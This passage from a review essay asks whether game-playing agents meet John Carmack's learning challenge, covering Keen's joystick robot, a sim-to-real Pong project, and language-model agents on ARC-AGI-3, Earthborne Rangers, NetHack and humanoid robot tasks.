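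This is good evidence that the apparatus works and that a fairly ordinary learning algorithm can handle a camera, motors and a human-like delay. It is much harder to tell how well the agents played, because Javed and colleagues report the average reward over an agent's whole life, including its first minutes of poor play, and do not compare the agents with people. That comparison would be difficult to make from their data, because the tags can only show 1, 0 or −1. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent gets the same reward for a dot worth 10 points as for a bonus item worth thousands.

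The robot's agents also did not learn especially quickly by the standards of simulation. Each trained on about 1.2 million frames of its game, three times the Atari 100k allowance. But their task was harder, because in Atari 100k there is no delay and the game pauses for every decision.

Each agent also learned just one game and started from scratch, so the experiment did not test forgetting or transfer. The hardware could probably handle such a test, since Carmack's draft benchmark would take about 44 hours, less than a third of the time the robots ran without help.

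The reward tags are the biggest difference from the joystick challenge. A student playing an obscure game has to work out from the screen what counts as doing well, but the tags give Keen's agent a signal that means the same thing in every game. Carmack has speculated that a curious agent might learn to read the score by itself.

### Moving to an identical robot

The second experiment tested whether a skill learned on one robot works on another. Javed and colleagues trained agents on the six games for six hours and then froze what the agents had learned. They tested each agent on the robot it had trained on and on a second robot of the same design, with a different joystick.

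The agents did worse on the unfamiliar robot in all six games, and the gap was largest in the games where timing mattered most. In Pong, the agent still moved its paddle in the right direction but kept narrowly missing the ball, evidently because its timing was tuned to the first robot's motors and joystick.

For Pong and Kangaroo, the team also let agents keep learning after the switch. Their performance dropped at first, then improved over the next six hours. Part of this gain may come from extra practice at the game, which is presumably why the team also followed agents that stayed on their original robot. Two or three runs per game are too few to measure the effect precisely, but they suggest that an agent can correct for a small change in its body only if it keeps learning.

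### Would a simulation do?

A five-and-a-half-hour run on the robot can't be sped up, whereas a simulator can run many games at once, far faster than real time. Carmack points out that adding a delay to the usual software takes only a couple of lines of code, so it is reasonable to ask why anyone should build a robot to study delay.

Javed and colleagues reply that if two robots of the same design differ enough to spoil an agent's play, a simulation will probably differ from a real robot even more. This inference is sensible but untested. For future work, they propose training agents in simulation for hundreds of millions of frames and then trying them on the robot. Their own result may also overstate the problem. When an agent has used only one joystick, nothing in its training rewards a style of play that works on others, but a simulator can train it on thousands of slightly different ones.

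The personal project *Sim2Real Reinforcement Learning for an Arcade-Playing Robot* tried this with Pong and a Stretch 3, a general-purpose mobile robot. Its author argues that the usual two-line delay is unrealistic because it still lets the simulated joystick jump from up to down within a thirtieth of a second. A real stick stays where it is for a moment and then passes through the middle. The author timed about 1,100 robot movements and built a simulation that reproduced these stages with randomly varying delays.

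Without any delay, the agent learned Pong in about 3 million steps. A constant delay raised this to around 50 million, and the resulting agent did poorly on the real robot. With random delays, training took about 500 million steps, or more than six months of play at 30 steps a second. The final agent won on the real robot, mostly by finding a spot where it hardly had to move.

So simulation can work, at least for one simple game, but the author had to measure the real robot first. The agent also needed about 800 times as many steps as Keen's agents took in a whole run. That would count heavily against an agent in Carmack's test, though it doesn't matter to an engineer who only wants a robot that plays Pong, since simulated steps are quick to run. For comparing how well agents remember old games and pick up new ones, a simulation with a realistic, varying delay would probably be adequate and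 much faster. The robot would be most useful for checking the best agents against problems that nobody thought to simulate, like the wrong gun firing in Atlantis.

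## Judging a pass: do pretrained language models count?

Carmack himself raised the main challenge to his research. In the *UpperBound 25 talk notes*, he asks whether a language model could carefully learn to do well in an environment absent from its training data. He writes that this would be an important "Bitter Lesson" even if the learning were "grotesquely inefficient".

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Richard Sutton looked back at decades of work on chess, Go, speech and vision. He argued that researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge of a subject into their programs, which helps at first, but that general methods using more computing power eventually do better. If language models can learn unfamiliar games, the lesson would apply again, this time against the short, clever algorithm that Carmack is looking for. One could also use the lesson against language models, because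 their head start consists of human knowledge taken from text.

Carmack's question had no good answer when he asked it in 2025. Researchers have since tested language-model agents on games and tasks that are supposed to be new to them. These agents are pretrained models with tools, some form of memory and a loop for taking actions.

### Games made to be unfamiliar

The closest thing to a direct test is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small two-dimensional puzzle games that the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation invented for the purpose. In Scientific American's *AI’s Achilles Heel*, the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, explains that existing video games such as Atari's are less suitable because the internet is full of material about popular games, and developers who know the games unintentionally pass some of that knowledge on to their agents. An ARC-AGI-3 player gets no instructions and has to find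 out what the controls do and what the goal is by acting. Each game has several levels, and each level teaches a small skill that the player must master to finish it.

The score depends on how many levels the player completes and how many actions it needs. About 500 members of the public played the games first, and the median number of actions among those who finished a level became the human baseline for that level. Only moves in the game count as actions. The game does not advance between moves, so a model can think for any length of time before each one.

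In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, on a scale where people score 100%, according to the foundation's blog post *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*. In August the company Prime Intellect reached 95.5% with Claude Opus 5. In *Prime Agent*, Karten, Zhang and Thomas describe the harness they used, the software that connects a model to the game and manages its memory. It gives the model a permanent Python session in which it can look up anything from its own past, write tools and revise its own instructions. Outside teams on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* play the public ARC-AGI-3 games, which developers can study in advance, so their scores are weaker evidence that a model can cope with something new.

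The foundation keeps most of the games in its own tests private. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored up to 99.9% on these tests. It needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation found that once a model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. The foundation had expected people to keep using fewer actions even after AI systems could finish the games.

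That score depended heavily on what the harness preserved. In the foundation's standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes, and Astra scored 62.7% at the highest reasoning setting. With a harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and summarised long conversations, it scored 98.6% at the same setting and 96.7% even with reasoning set to "none". Neither harness contained advice about particular games.

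So the answer to Carmack's question is yes, at least for small puzzle games that wait for the player. Astra used experience reasonably efficiently, but it was expensive to run. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, while the human testers received about $13 for each game they tried and $5 more for each one they completed. The foundation says Astra clears the bar it set with ARC-AGI-3, but it doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and nothing in them happens by chance.

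### Practice at a board game

The human testers spent about ten minutes on each ARC-AGI-3 game. Carmack also wants an agent that keeps getting better at a harder game, and language models took longer to show any sign of such improvement.

The research organisation Epoch AI tests this with Earthborne Rangers, a fairly obscure card-based board game in which the player explores a wilderness. Epoch uses one part of the game, which has 21 objectives and takes an experienced player two to four hours to play through. The models get the rulebook, a card database and a map. They play the same part repeatedly and can keep notes between attempts.

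Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported that the scores of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed roughly flat over 30 playthroughs, far below the 20 objectives of an experienced player. The main problem was fatigue, which removes cards from the player's deck and ends the day when the deck runs out. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both took 2.1 fatigue a round, compared with about 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for a random player, and they didn't get better at avoiding it. They also tried few different decks, although a strong deck may allow twice the score of a weak one. When Epoch gave the models an expert's strategic advice, they gained only 2 to 3.5 objectives, so poor note-taking can't have been the whole problem.

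Newer models do learn. Epoch now takes a model's better score from the last two of ten playthroughs and compares it with the model's better score when it gets only two playthroughs and has to do well immediately. This separates the benefit of practice from the skill the model had at the start. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from the extra practice in one setting, and other leading models gained two or three. At the time of the July study, the gains were around zero or negative.

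Thirteen people completed the same experiment through a similar text interface, and the best achieved all 21 objectives. Frontier models now beat the median person on average and occasionally match the best. Astra also found a card that let it skip much of the game's travel and fatigue. It used the card to get a perfect score in more than half of its attempts, according to *Benjamin Ou*, the Epoch AI staff page of one of the benchmark's researchers. Epoch has since banned the card, though it calls the strategy legitimate. The best human player had used the card too.

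The gains may not continue for long. Epoch stopped running longer tests of 18 playthroughs in September because the extra playthroughs made little difference, whereas a person may need dozens to master the game. But the trend is clearly upward, and it isn't limited to one board game. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench*, a benchmark of long practical tasks, finds that agents improve as they work and that their learning speed has doubled about every three months across model generations.

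### An old dungeon and a new body

NetHack is a dungeon game from the 1980s in which one careless move can end a run of many hours. In BALROG's *NetHack Learning Environment*, the best language model of an earlier generation, OpenAI's o1-preview, got an average of 1.57% of the way through the game. GPT-6 Astra won on 21 September 2026. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) describes how the model wrote its entire harness, including code for the tedious parts and files for its memory. It came close on the first attempt and won on the third, after 37,140 turns.

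Astra had a lot of help with NetHack, because it could consult the game's source code and players have been writing guides for decades. Kenny reasonably points out that models could always explain the game and still died in it, so playing well takes more than knowledge. But success in a game this well documented doesn't show how a model would do in environments outside its training data. The same is true of Portal, a famous puzzle game that Astra finished in 24 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*. Three attempts at NetHack are also too few to tell whether Astra improved with practice or had better luck the third time.

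A robot's body may be new to a model even when the task is familiar. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which models control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model gets five practice episodes. It then attempts the task in ten new scenes with a different room, lighting and layout, keeping only the notes and code it wrote. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43.

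Astra succeeded every time at playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart. The piano task is probably the most like working a joystick. But in 90 episodes, all the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. A total of 61 doesn't show how much the five practice episodes helped, since Astra might have managed many of the tasks without them.

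Keen's robot and the Stretch 3 have learned video games with a real joystick, but people chose the games beforehand and arranged how the agents would receive rewards. In Carmack's "reality check", by contrast, the games would come as a surprise.

### What people bring to a new game

Someone who thinks these results should count can point out that people don't learn new games from nothing either. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues tested this in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018). They had people play a simple platform game, then changed its graphics so that new players could no longer recognise things like ladders and enemies by their looks. People finished the ordinary game in about two minutes but needed more than 20 for the most heavily disguised versions.

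The student who learns an obscure game in an hour therefore relies on years of experience with objects, ladders and probably other games. If that is allowed, it seems unfair to disqualify a model for what it learned before the test. The tenfold difference is hard to reconcile with Kamradt's remark that people don't really have training data, apart from "a few evolutionary priors".

Losing most of the familiar cues didn't bring people down to the level of today's Atari agents, however. The players in the experiment still finished well within Carmack's hour. Either people are also much better at learning, or they rely on deeper assumptions that a change of graphics can't remove, for example that pressing the same button will usually have the same effect.

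Carmack wants agents to transfer what they have learned to new games, so he can't object to prior knowledge itself. His joystick challenge doesn't forbid pretraining, as long as the game is obscure. ARC-AGI-3 is stricter because its games had never been published when the foundation made them.

Language-model agents can also do without the markers that give Keen's robot its reward. Carmack mentions in his notes that a language model that accepts images can read the score from a screenshot. In ARC-AGI-3, Astra had to work out what the goal was, which is much closer to the position of a student picking up an unknown game.

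### Notes, familiar patterns and slow thinking

The case against counting these models starts with the fact that their weights stay fixed as they play. Whatever they learn about a game is in their notes, their saved code or the text they are currently processing. If someone deleted all of that, Astra would be as it was before its first game. Fixed weights protect it from catastrophic forgetting, but they also make it depend on the quality of its notes. Astra's drop from 98.6% to 62.7% suggests that its notes left out a lot that it needed. In July, an outside audit of Epoch's benchmark found that agents left contradictions in their notes and filled the notes with irrelevant anecdotes.

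Carmack's views on this support both sides. He considers it practical for an agent to keep a perfect record of its history, so he could hardly call a notebook cheating. But he distinguishes facts from understanding, and thinks that what an agent learns through reinforcement learning is fundamentally different from a record of what happened. "You mine facts for understanding", he writes. By that standard, a list of past moves wouldn't be enough. Some of Astra's notes go further and state general rules of the game in its own shorthand. In another harness that let it run code, it wrote a program for a maze game that predicted where the guards would move and checked its predictions against what happened. That looks a lot like understanding, although the model stores it outside its network.

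Another objection is that the games may resemble something in the training data. ARC Prize keeps most of its test games private, but a company could train a model on the public ones to teach it their general style. The rise from under 1% to 99.9% in a few months raises the suspicion that something like this helped. Epoch suspected in July that models were still limited by what their training covered. But Astra's release also brought a large improvement at Earthborne Rangers, which few companies would have a reason to train on. Special preparation for ARC-AGI-3 is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

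Speed is the more serious problem for a test like Carmack's. ARC-AGI-3, Earthborne Rangers and NetHack all wait for the player, whereas Keen's robot has 67 milliseconds for each action. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on letting language models operate robots, lists the long delay between commands as a current limitation. It attributes the delay to slow thinking and slow internet connections, and predicts that both will improve.

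A model can get round its slowness by writing a fast program to play for it. Anthropic found something similar with robots before GPT-6 appeared. Models mostly failed when they had to drive the joints themselves, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller. If a model watched an unknown game for a while and then wrote a program that played it from the screen image, it would have learned the game in a sense that matters to most people. Carmack once said that a programmer who managed this would deserve to win, and by that standard he would have to accept the model's success too. If the model used the program to train a separate network over millions of frames, it would be less clear whether the model or the network had learned the game.

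### A sceptical paper, and what happened next

Julian Togelius, a game researcher at New York University, and his colleagues make the sceptical case in a 2026 paper, which NYU Tandon summarises in *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game*. They argue that reinforcement learning produces agents that fail after small changes to a game, and that language models do surprisingly badly at games they don't know. When a language model does succeed, it usually relies on elaborate software made for that game and does much worse without it. Togelius and his colleagues think a general player should learn a new game in about the time a skilled person needs, perhaps tens of hours, without earlier exposure or huge amounts of simulated play.

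Later results have made part of this out of date. Astra played unknown puzzle games better than the typical person, using a harness that wasn't made for any of them. The NetHack harness was made for that game, but the model made it. The claim that language models have no way to build up knowledge over a long period of play fairly described Epoch's results in July, but it is now too strong. The claim that they perform worse without the right software has held up better, though the software Astra needed was a good general memory.

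Togelius and his colleagues also observe that programming is a kind of game, with clear rules and quick feedback, and that AI systems have mastered it. This helps explain why they were too pessimistic. Astra turns an unfamiliar puzzle into a programming problem, with a description of the state, a set of rules and a search for the right moves. This should work well when the rules are exact and nothing changes between moves. It will probably work less well for a fast game with a flickering picture, where much of the skill is in timing. Togelius and his colleagues also set a standard for full video games that is much more demanding than ARC-AGI-3, and none of the results above meets it.

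Language-model agents start a new game with a great deal of prior knowledge, unlike Atari agents trained from scratch, but they have demonstrated it mainly in games that pause until the agent acts.

| Condition | BBF | Keen's robot | Language-model agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen game | New to the network, known to its designers | New to the network, known to its designers | Yes, in ARC-AGI-3 |
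| Pixels only | Yes, with the score supplied as reward | Camera image, with reward from markers | Partly: simple grids in ARC-AGI-3, text in NetHack and EBR-bench |
| Real time | No | Yes | No, in these three games |
| Human-scale experience | Yes, under two hours a game | Nearly, five and a half hours a game | Yes, in ARC-AGI-3 and EBR-bench |
| Retention | Not tested across games | Not tested across games | Within one game, through notes and context |
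| Transfer | None, starts each game afresh | None between games | From pretraining; not measured from one new game to the next |
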